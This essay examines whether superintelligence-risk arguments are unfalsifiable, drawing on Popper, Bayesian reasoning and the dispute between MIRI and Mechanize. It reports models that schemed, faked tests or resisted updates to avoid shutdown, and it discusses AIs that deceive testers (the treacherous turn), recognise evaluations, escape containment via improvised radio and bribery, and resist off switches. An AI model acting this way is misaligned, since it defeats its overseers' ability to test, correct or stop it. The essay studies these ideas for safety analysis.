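# Whether safety arguments that assume a superintelligent adversary are unfalsifiable

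## What the objection says and what would count as a test

Some arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence assume a superintelligent adversary, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Discussions of how to contain such an AI tend to follow one pattern. Someone proposes a safeguard, such as keeping the AI on a computer with no internet connection, and someone else replies that a superintelligence would find a way around it, perhaps by persuading a staff member to plug in the cable. If the safeguard is changed so that two staff members must agree, the reply is that the AI would persuade both. Proposals for an off switch get a similar reply. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, in Nautilus, says that a superintelligent AI "would anticipate every way possible for it to be unplugged" and would counter any attempt.

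Critics call this reply unfalsifiable because it fits every proposal equally well, even ones nobody has made yet, so no observation could count against it. They add that if the reply is sound, no amount of testing could support a claim that a safeguard works, and safety research would have nothing to measure.

### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science, proposed falsifiability as a way to distinguish scientific theories from other kinds. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that "Unicorns exist" is not, since failing to see a unicorn in one place leaves open that one lives somewhere else. Popper often contrasted Einstein with Freud. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted a different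 shift in starlight passing the sun than Newton's did, so Arthur Eddington's measurement during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. Freud's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child (repression) and a man who risks his life to save one (sublimation), so it ruled out neither act and predicted neither.

The reply about the superintelligence is more like the unicorn example than the swan example, because it asserts that some sequence of actions would defeat the safeguard without saying which. Popper invented a claim of the same form, quoted in a forum thread begun by Pelle (2019), *Karl Popper*, that there exists a series of Latin couplets which, recited in the right manner at a certain time and place, makes the Devil appear. Somebody might prove this true by finding the verses, but nobody could prove it false, because there are always more verses to try. Popper added that in a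 large enough universe such a statement is, formally speaking, almost certain to be true, and that no evidence can lower its probability. This partly explains why the reply about superintelligence persuades people, since it seems that one of endlessly many possible plans must work.

Popper accepted that scientists could keep a theory after an observation seemed to contradict it. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Their rescue of the theory was fair because it produced a new prediction that could have failed. Popper called rescues that produce no such prediction ad hoc. He also held, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that the parties must agree beforehand which observations would refute a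 theory. The claim that "the AI would persuade the guard" can meet this standard if the person making it specifies which guards, how much conversation, and what result would change their mind.

The best-known example of an argument that fails the standard comes from religion. In Flew's short 1950 paper, *Theology & Falsification*, two explorers find a clearing full of flowers and weeds, and one believes that a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds. After each failure to detect the gardener, the believer qualifies the claim, saying the gardener is invisible, then intangible, then scentless. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications" and asked believers what event they would accept as a disproof. His question applies unchanged to AI, but the parable fits less well because the explorers searched an actual clearing, whereas nobody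 has yet built the AI in the safeguard argument.

### How a stated limit makes a claim testable

"For every safeguard there is some way round it" is what Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), called an "all-and-some" statement: for every thing of one kind, there exists some thing of another. An instance can confirm such a statement, but whether anything can refute it depends on how precisely it specifies where to look. A record of someone who began life in a test tube and was never joined to anyone by an umbilical cord would refute "Everybody has a mother", but a lifetime of failing to meet a soul-mate would not refute "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". Watkins's medical example is closer to the AI case. No number of failed trials can refute "A cure exists", while "three years of hard research will turn up a cure" can be shown false on a known date.

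He also imagined a mermaid living in a region of which an explorer can search a random tenth. The chance of seeing her is 0.1. That chance shrinks as the region grows, and falls to zero if the region has no boundary. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a failed search should change a belief. Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50% likely that a safeguard has a hole. If testers search nine tenths of the places where a hole could be and find none, the estimate should drop to about 9%. If they search only one tenth, it should drop to about 47%. Without knowing how large the space is, nobody can say how far the estimate should drop. These figures assume that a hole is equally likely to be anywhere, which makes the search look more informative than it is, because a cleverer opponent will look exactly where the testers did not think to.

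Such a claim can be refutable even without a limit on the search, if it specifies what structure the hidden thing must have. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, found a counterexample to Watkins in economics. The standard theory of consumer choice implies that for every consumer there exists a function that represents their preferences, and it sets no range in which to look for the function. Yet a consumer who strictly prefers tea to coffee, likes coffee at least as much as juice, and likes juice at least as much as tea refutes the claim, because no function can rank the three drinks that way. By the same reasoning, an AI whose choices run in a circle would refute "every advanced AI pursues one consistent goal", but it would not refute "every advanced AI has some hidden aim", because that claim doesn't specify any structure for the aim.

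### Untestable is not the same as false

People use "unfalsifiable" for at least three situations. Sometimes no conceivable observation could refute a claim, as with the Latin verses. Sometimes a test is conceivable but nobody has the means to run it. Sometimes the test will certainly take place, but the result will arrive too late to be useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, puts its own fears in the last group. MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy statement that the capabilities it fears most can't really be demonstrated until the chance to act has passed.

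None of the three makes a claim false. An engineer who warns that a dam will burst in the next great flood may be right, and it would be foolish to dismiss the warning because the flood hasn't come yet. Popper did not think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless, and he allowed that they can become testable later. His example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was Copernicus's sun-centred universe, which at first gave no predictions that could have refuted it. But an untestable claim lacks one of the ordinary grounds for confidence. The engineer can supply other grounds by pointing to cracks and calculating loads. Someone who is 99% sure of a catastrophe, but can point to nothing that would look different beforehand if they were wrong, has to get that certainty from argument alone.

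The objection applies differently to claims of danger and claims of safety. A danger claim holds that a system or safeguard will fail, or that nothing short of some measure will prevent failure. A safety claim holds that a system or safeguard will not fail in a stated way against a stated adversary. In their most sweeping forms, the danger claim is that some attack succeeds and the safety claim is that none does. One successful attack refutes the sweeping safety claim, but no number of failed attacks proves it, an asymmetry that the researcher Cormac Herley has pointed out in computer security. The same successful attack would prove the sweeping danger claim, which nothing can refute.

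Popper held that we can provisionally accept a universal claim once it has survived severe tests. That standard is hard to apply to a superintelligence, because the people running the tests are weaker than the opponent they are testing for. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it may be impossible to predict the actions of a system more intelligent than oneself. If so, neither safety claims about such a system nor confident forecasts of disaster have any support. Some say that nobody could ever show a superintelligent system to be safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* replies that engineers write predictable programs every day.

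### Does falsifiability belong to one theory or to a pair?

MIRI's strategy statement, which called for governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, set off a long argument over whether its forecasts were testable. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), the researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, against the 80% or more that he attributed to several people at MIRI. He complained that they rarely predicted anything new about the period before the catastrophe. (He repeated the charge the next year in an essay for his company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.)

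One commenter answered that endpoints are often easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one in 2<sup>60</sup>. Similarly, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict its moves. Barnett granted that such cases exist, but said that chemistry and physics offer strong grounds for expecting a particular end state and that he had seen no comparable grounds for AI. The chess analogy also assumes that humanity and the AI are two players in one game, that the AI wants to win, and that everyone knows what winning is. Another participant observed that people who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something before it too. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where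 in the sky it will be next month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, then objected to the word "unfalsifiable" itself. He wrote that falsifiability is "a symmetric two-place relation". Calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y predict the same things, which makes Y equally unfalsifiable. Forecasts of doom and forecasts of a good outcome agree about nearly everything until it is too late, so in his view the charge applies to both or to neither.

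Another commenter disagreed, citing the Second Coming. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes "he will never return" and confirms "he will return." If he does not, neither claim is settled, so tomorrow's events could refute only the first claim. Kokotajlo replied that if a theory gives the return some chance of happening each day, it loses a little credibility with every day that passes without it. The commenter preferred to keep the usual definition, on which a claim is falsifiable if a test could logically contradict it, and to call two theories with identical predictions indistinguishable.

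Both ideas are useful, and they answer different questions. Popper's concerns the form of a single claim. Kokotajlo's concerns whether the evidence to hand can separate two rivals, and Bayes' rule gives it an exact form:

odds of X against Y after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if X) ÷ (probability of the evidence if Y)

When both theories give the evidence the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance to AI systems resisting shutdown in tests by a certain date, and an optimist gives it 40%. If the systems resist, the odds shift towards the pessimist by a factor of two, and if they don't, the odds shift towards the optimist by a factor of three. These numbers are invented, but this is the kind of statement Barnett was asking for. One pessimist in the thread did predict that there would still be no clear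 theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Plenty of optimists would have predicted that too, so it does little to separate the two camps.

Kokotajlo's point therefore rules out inferring that a claim is false because it is unfalsifiable. It does not make the two sides equally likely, because evidence that fits both equally well leaves the starting odds unchanged. Barnett thought the record of past technologies made the starting odds of doom low.

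### Limits on an adversary

How testable a claim is depends heavily on what the adversary can do. An unlimited adversary has no limit on computing power or, in the strongest version, on knowledge or action either, while a bounded adversary has stated limits. The word "superintelligence" does not imply an unlimited adversary, although an article in Scientific American describes superintelligence as AI with "godlike powers", which taken literally would be one.

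A bank card with a four-digit PIN illustrates which resources can limit an attacker. The card locks after three wrong tries, so a thief who knows nothing about the number and can only type in guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting it right. A superintelligent thief with a warehouse of computers has the same chance, because there is nothing to calculate. The binding constraint, meaning the resource whose increase would change the outcome, is the number of attempts. The odds improve greatly if the thief has information, such as that the owner uses a birth year. If the thief has tools to open the chip and read it, the limit on attempts may no longer matter. If the thief can copy a scrambled record of the PIN and check guesses against it at home, a computer will try all 10,000 in a fraction of a second. Computing power and time would limit the same home attack on a password of twenty random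 letters, because trying every combination at a trillion guesses a second would take more than 600 million years.

A bounded safety claim names a safeguard, a set of limits and a small number ε, and asserts that every adversary within the limits has at most a chance ε of getting through. People can check each part and may find it wrong. Claims of danger are also easier to test when they are this specific. For example, "A system of this size, given a week and a text channel, will talk its way past this guard" is a claim that someone could test in a week.

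Computing power, the number of calculations an agent can carry out in the time available, is different from the quality of the method that uses it. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer that starts at the top may need a million steps. The same computer needs only twenty if it opens the list in the middle and keeps discarding the wrong half. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argued that methods for building AI were improving at least as fast as the computers, mostly through small experiments, so a ban on ever-larger training runs would hardly slow that part of progress. A cap on chips thus limits what an adversary can achieve only in combination with a claim about the best method for the task. That claim is easy to make for the PIN, because no method beats guessing, but nobody knows the best method for persuading a guard.

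### Three claims in one argument

The argument that began with the unplugged computer usually combines three claims. The first is that the AI would be hostile, or at least would want things incompatible with human survival. The second is that a hostile AI would win. The third is that no test done beforehand could reveal whether the AI was hostile. Barnett's summary of MIRI's case contains the first two. It describes an AI whose long-term values bear almost no relation to the values its makers tried to give it, and which improves itself until it can do almost anything physically possible.

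Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. Barnett's question about whether a chess AI wants to win at all is separate from how well it plays. A person who thinks hostile systems are likely may still think that a hostile system with a fixed number of chips and no body would lose. Experiments on what AI systems aim at are evidence about hostility, while limits on computing, information and physical means bear mainly on who would win. Assuming an unlimited adversary settles who would win, since an opponent with no limits wins by definition.

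The claim about testing is the one that makes the whole argument look unfalsifiable, but its supporters do not hold it absolutely. MIRI says in the same statement that it supports other people's efforts to demonstrate "intermediate or precursor capabilities", which would be pointless if people could learn nothing about stronger systems from weaker ones. A commenter on the statement put the disagreement more narrowly, saying that ChatGPT counts against a prediction about superintelligence only if systems like ChatGPT are a guide to how a superintelligence will be built. Each time a new generation of systems arrives, people can check how far results from the previous one carry over.

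## The dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The best-known recent statement of the danger claim is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. Barnett and his two co-founders at Mechanize replied in November 2025 with the essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Mechanize's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

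### Alien motives and a single try

A training procedure called gradient descent gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside an AI model so that its outputs score better. Nobody writes the model's aims into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which "trained" humans to have children and produced creatures that like ice cream and invented birth control. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could hardly have predicted either. They likewise expect the drives that form inside an AI model, which they call alien, to fit its training well enough while the model is weak, but to lead it away from what it was trained to do once it has more power and more options.

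In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when a superintelligence (or a group of them) could do so if it preferred to. They argue that researchers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After, on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it.

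They illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could make him mock dictator of a town first, but you wouldn't learn much, since Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. An AI under test is in a similar position, because it sees no real chance of taking over. Testers might trick it into believing it had one, but an AI that falls for the trick is not the AI they are worried about. Testers could also read its internal states to work out what it would do, but that depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody can check the theory until After.

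*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the complaint that its argument is unscientific by saying that the conditions that matter sometimes can't be tested, as designers of space probes know, and that engineers who succeed anyway do so because they have strong theories, which AI lacks. Newtonian mechanics passed an enormous number of tests but would still have given wrong answers to anyone using it to send a parcel to another star at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. This example shows that tests can mislead about new conditions, but also that evidence of the problem was available beforehand to anyone who measured carefully enough.

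### An adversary within the laws of physics

The book's argument does not require an unlimited adversary. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, or perhaps much faster, and that never sleep and can copy themselves. They support the figure with a rough calculation. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If it takes a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person (10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100). They say the estimate leaves out the computing needed to decide whether a neuron fires. It also doesn't show how much hardware or electricity such a mind would need, or how much the speed would help if its next step were a week-long laboratory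 experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think even a modest advantage might be enough for a hostile AI to win, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. So the claim that the AI would win is a judgement about history and technology, and it could be mistaken. The definition of After makes this easy to miss, because if After means that the AI could kill everyone, an attempt would succeed by definition. Whether a particular system, with a certain number of chips and a certain level of access to factories, has reached that point is an empirical question. A response to the book from RAND, an American research institute, starts from limits like these on an AI's resources.

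### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett and colleagues begin with the book's claim that a superintelligence would be hostile. By their count, the chapter meant to establish this has roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no experimental research. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory with testable consequences for earlier systems. Because they find none, they call the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

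They also give a reason to think that the hostility claim is false. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. That makes training more like upbringing than like evolution. A child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. When the essay reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one commenter there answered Barnett and colleagues that developers don't choose those billions of numbers one by one. They choose a simple scoring rule and a rule for updating, both of which would fit easily into a genome. (Developers do also choose the training data, which is the part that most resembles an upbringing.)

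Barnett and colleagues also dispute the claim that tests cannot reveal hostility. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that friendly talk from a chatbot is weak evidence of friendliness, because its makers trained it to talk that way and many different aims could produce the same talk. Barnett and colleagues reply that this argument would apply to anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They add that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that were not in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

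The cookie example works because people know that office baking is common and mass poisoning by colleagues is extremely rare, so they start with almost no suspicion and don't need evidence that the cookies are safe. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences. Developers also adjust an AI thousands of times until it looks well-intentioned, which nobody has done to the colleague. The example does show that the mere possibility of bad motives is no reason to believe in them, but it doesn't establish how likely they are in an AI to begin with.

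Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said their theory had been compatible with this all along. Popper would have called that an ad hoc rescue. The charge is again about whether AI would be hostile, and settling it would require predictions dated before language models appeared.

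The critics also dispute the claim that humanity gets only one try, arguing that power comes in degrees. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, during which people can observe problems and correct them. They also cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. This argument is also about testing, though it comes closer than anything else in the essay to addressing who would win, since an AI of middling power would lose. But gradual growth gives people more tests without testing the final case, because however slowly AI's power grows, there is still a first moment at which an attempt to take over would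 succeed.

Finally, they compare the book with theology. They see elaborate theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", long chains of abstract reasoning, and a choice between salvation and extinction with nothing in between. Here they object to the adversary's powers, but they offer no argument that a real superintelligence would have less power than the book supposes. They even grant that genetically enhanced humans could, after enough generations, easily defeat everybody else. Nearly all of the essay is about hostility and testing, and it barely addresses the claim that a hostile AI would win. A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions, which the review weights equally: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

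### What current models show

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite the behaviour of existing systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they give six lines of evidence, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that schemed and left itself secret notes, an Anthropic experiment in which nine of ten models acted out a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update, a model that faked its programming tests, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. They say the list looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts.

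Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is human. One of the six, for example, is the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a name based on a real person. S.K., who published a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, offers stranger cases, such as a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online. S.K. adds that human motives would not be very reassuring anyway, given what Germans did under the Nazis. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous.

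The argument over "alien" and "human" drives is hard to settle because both words are so broad. If "alien" covers anything the developers did not intend, it includes imitating Hitler, and if "human" covers anything some human has done, it includes that and nearly every other misdeed. A better test would be how often things go wrong. Suppose one theory implies that two conversations in 10,000 go badly wrong and its rival implies one. A single bad conversation then doubles the odds in favour of the first theory, while a single good one lowers them by about a hundredth of one per cent. This is why a shocking transcript seems to be much stronger evidence than an ordinary one. But ordinary transcripts are vastly more numerous, and over a million conversations the difference between the two rates would be unmistakable. Neither the website nor the essay gives an expected rate.

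Yudkowsky and Soares say on the same page that AIs being useful to most people most of the time is "not in tension" with their theory. But if bad behaviour supports the theory, good behaviour has to count against it at least slightly. They could reply that behaviour under strange or stressful conditions is what matters, and they do say to look there. They have a similar answer to results that seem to favour the optimists. Some Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful, but in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* they write that models with many brittle substitutes for real harmlessness would resist too. That may well be right, but to tell whether it is also an after-the-fact explanation to protect the theory, we would need to know what they would have said if the models had given in.

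### Arguments without experiments

Some of the essay's critics reject the demand for experiments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. If someone can describe how a model could fake its way through training, that is a reason for concern even if no current model can do it. This is a fair reply to the claim that an argument without data is worthless, but it shows only that something could happen, whereas the book's title claims that it will.

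Optimists have structural arguments too. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that this leaves more room for error. He also doubts that the motives would be so alien, because models begin their training on a vast amount of human writing and must learn early what people mean by words like "honesty".

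S.K. lists three claims, any one of which would defeat the book's argument if true: ultrapowerful AI is impossible, people can align it by testing weaker systems, or alignment carries over easily from weaker systems to stronger ones. People can partly test the third claim with each new generation of models.

Yudkowsky joined a long argument on the Forum about whose income biased whom, explaining that a gift of cryptocurrency was meant to leave him free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice, first in 2001, when he realised that alignment might need work, and again in the early 2020s, when he concluded that the technical work would not finish in time. He became more worried each time, so these changes do not indicate what evidence would make him worry less.

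### The burden of proof on both sides

"We will make AI safe by iteration" is also a forecast. It implies that serious faults will show up before they are fatal and that people will notice and fix them. The history of cars and aeroplanes supports it, as do the improvements from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but all of that evidence comes from Before. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that conditions in which mistakes are survivable might likewise resemble the lethal ones in the ways that matter, but they might not. S.K. points to AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one of them has gone wrong, because researchers can't read its reasoning. Fiction isn't evidence that this will happen, but the scenario suggests monitoring whether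 people can still read how the models reason.

In a 2017 blog post, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complained of one-sided demands for proof. He coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for the habit of assuming that a hypothesis one dislikes is false until the other side proves it, as one might assume that all swans are white until someone produces one that isn't. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, had dismissed superintelligence within a century as a "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagined an opponent who instead assumed that superintelligence was attainable until somebody proved there was an obstacle, such as a theorem that only blind search could find a working design. He thought both attitudes equally arbitrary and wanted the two hypotheses treated alike.

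His example was about whether people can build a superintelligence by 2100, not whether it would be hostile, but the habit is the same in both disputes. One side says "show me an AI that plots to kill everyone", and the other says "prove that your method will work on a superintelligence". Häggström's advice fits Kokotajlo's view that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, but it leaves open who should have to prove what before anyone builds a superintelligence. S.K. notes that even a 20% chance of genocide would be far too high, and someone could agree with that while thinking the book's argument weak.

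### Sceptical theism

Danaher (2015) drew a more careful comparison with theology ten years before the essay, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics had proposed keeping a new AI in a closed environment and testing it many times before letting it out. Bostrom replied that a clever enough unfriendly AI would behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, which he called the "treacherous turn".

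Sceptical theists argue similarly in defence of God. They are answering the argument that some suffering, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire with no one around, seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about what reasons God might have to infer that suffering is pointless because it seems so. Bostrom likewise rejects the inference that an AI is benign because it seems so.

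Danaher was interested in the practical consequences of this. Critics of sceptical theism say that a believer who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding has no clear reason to help, since the suffering might serve some good beyond human understanding. In Bostrom's case, the problem comes from his suggestion that an AI might fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. If so, a dangerous AI might already exist. Danaher's examples were IBM's Watson and Google's self-driving car. One could conclude that the idea is absurd and should be dropped or revised, much as people ignore Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, or that Bostrom was not worried enough and all AI research should stop. Danaher took this conflict as a sign that the field had to decide how likely a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

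He mentioned that God is supposed to be maximally powerful and intelligent while an AI would only be very powerful and intelligent, but he thought the comparison survived this difference. The difference matters a great deal for testing. Unlike a perfect deceiver, which leaves no trace, a limited one has to work out which situations are tests, keep its story consistent and hide the effort. Bostrom himself allowed that testers might briefly be able to catch the AI before it realised that it needed to deceive anyone.

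### How much thirty clean tests should count

Suppose someone starts out thinking that an AI is 50% likely to be hostile, and that a friendly AI would pass every test. If a hostile AI never makes a mistake, it would pass every test too. The probability that the AI is hostile therefore stays at 50%, no matter how many tests it passes.

Now suppose its limits make a hostile AI slip in 10% of tests, each independent of the others. It gets through 30 tests with probability 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4.2%. By Bayes' rule the suspicion falls to 0.042 ÷ (0.042 + 1), or about 4%. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

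| If the AI is hostile | Chance that it passes 30 tests | Suspicion after 30 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| It never slips | 100% | 50% |
| It slips in 1% of tests, independently | 74% | 43% |
| It slips in 10% of tests, independently | 4.2% | 4% |
| It slips with a 10% chance, but the 30 tests amount to one test repeated | 90% | 47% |
| There is a 20% chance that it recognises every test and never slips; otherwise it slips in 10%, independently | 23% | 19% |

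Tests are independent if passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. Real tests are seldom independent, because the same few people write them and run them on the same model in the same kind of simulated office. An AI that has learned to recognise one will probably recognise others. In the last row of the table, the suspicion would still be about 17% even if the AI passed a million tests, because all the remaining doubt is about whether the tests work at all.

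Bob argues that a hostile AI may instead pass because nothing in the test was worth being hostile for, in which case it needs no skill at deception. Its slip rate would then be zero however few chips it had, so limiting its computing power would not make the tests more informative. A temptation that the AI believes is real would help. Testers can partly check whether the AI believes it by mixing tests with real work and measuring how well the model tells them apart. They can also deliberately train a model to be hostile and count how often their tests catch it. This would replace the invented 10% with a measured number, though a model that people made hostile may be easier to catch than one that became hostile by accident.

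## An unlimited adversary as a design rule and in a proof

Yudkowsky and Soares keep their superintelligence within the laws of physics, so how much power it would have is a question of fact. In a rule for AI designers, Yudkowsky instead imagined an agent with no limits, and a group of computer scientists did the same in a mathematical proof. Neither the rule nor the proof is a forecast, but both are easy to mistake for predictions about real machines.

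### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something terrible, they have written a program that only ignorance or weakness keeps from hurting people. He wants them to treat this as a bug even if they are sure the AI will never have such power. Similarly, a robot lawnmower that steers at people's feet is faulty even if its blade is too blunt to cut anyone.

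His own example is a rocket. If NASA's engineers found that their code would blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up, they would fix it even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the failure shows that the code gets some more general case wrong.

The rule changes what designers build. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. That works only if the gains come slowly enough for a human to react. An AI built to pass the test would detect any unapproved new ability and pause until somebody approved it. A list of forbidden plans has a similar weakness, since it fails as soon as the AI thinks of something that isn't on it. With a list of permitted plans, new options stay unused until someone adds them.

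The test is a special case of the *Non-adversarial principle* from Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. Under this principle, designers should never run a program that searches for ways to hurt them and rely on the search finding nothing. For example, an AI with an off switch should want the switch to be there. Guards, disconnected cables and metal cages that block radio signals are secondary precautions, like the concrete shell that engineers build around a nuclear reactor even though they don't plan on a meltdown.

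Nobody knows how to build such an AI. An AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee afterwards. If its makers add a desire for an off switch to exist, it will still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever humans want to press it, it has a reason to stop humans from wanting to.

A design rule is neither true nor false, so no observation could refute it. People can still judge it by its drawbacks and by whether it finds faults that other methods miss. One drawback is that the rule is hard to apply to today's AI models. NASA's engineers could read their code and work out how four planets would affect it, but AI models get their behaviour from training, so their designers often can't say what a model would do with unlimited power. The rule is also very demanding. Any bridge would collapse under unlimited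 weight, and nobody considers that a design fault, although the comparison is a little unfair because engineers know roughly what lorries weigh and a bridge doesn't search for heavier ones.

A commenter on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asked whether an AI made of many parts had to stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the rest did not. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious, and that whether it was worth the effort depended on how likely such large gaps in power were, which is an empirical question. The reply was that designers should make the AI detect the gap and shut down. That may be good advice, but it leaves open how much other safety work they should give up for it.

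### From "design as if" to "it will be"

An AI with unlimited power wins by definition, so the test lets designers concentrate on what the AI would try to do. That is a reasonable way to look for hostile aims, but a design's failing the test is not evidence that a real AI would win.

Yudkowsky is right that it is hard to be extremely confident about an upper limit on an advanced AI's power. Designers therefore shouldn't stake everything on one guess about that limit. But this uncertainty doesn't justify the forecast that the AI will exceed every limit anyone proposes. That forecast needs further evidence, just as someone who says a lock won't hold needs evidence about the lock.

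Yudkowsky doesn't take that step when he describes the test. He recommends fallbacks in case the first line of defence fails, and he wants them to work against an AI with "realistic amounts of power" that can't break the laws of physics. Claims about those fallbacks assume a bounded adversary, and engineers can test some of them, such as whether a metal cage blocks a phone signal.

### Tic-tac-toe and the world outside the board

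Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a reason why an AI's options are hard to guess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" if people can't foresee the strategies it might use. It needn't be smarter than people overall, since it may just consider strategies that they don't.

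The strong version involves facts that people don't know. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

Within the rules of tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. But an AI might act outside them. Arbital imagines one that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face.

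Both halves of this example are testable. A single loss by a human who played the strategy correctly would refute the claim about the board. Outside the board, the plan needs transistors that can transmit, a receiver in range, money and a willing bystander, and people can measure or remove each of these. But they can't rule out some other plan that nobody has thought of, just as they can't rule out the existence of Popper's Latin verses.

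The Deep Blue argument also shows less than it seems to. People who couldn't predict where Deep Blue would move its bishop still knew what colour the square would be, because the rules of chess keep a bishop on one colour. Many safety claims need only a limit of this kind, not a prediction of every move. The rules guarantee the limit in chess, but elsewhere it depends on physics and engineering, which people can get wrong.

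### A harm-checker would solve the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of the limits of computing itself. Their proof relies on the halting problem. A revised version of the paper appeared in a journal in January 2021.

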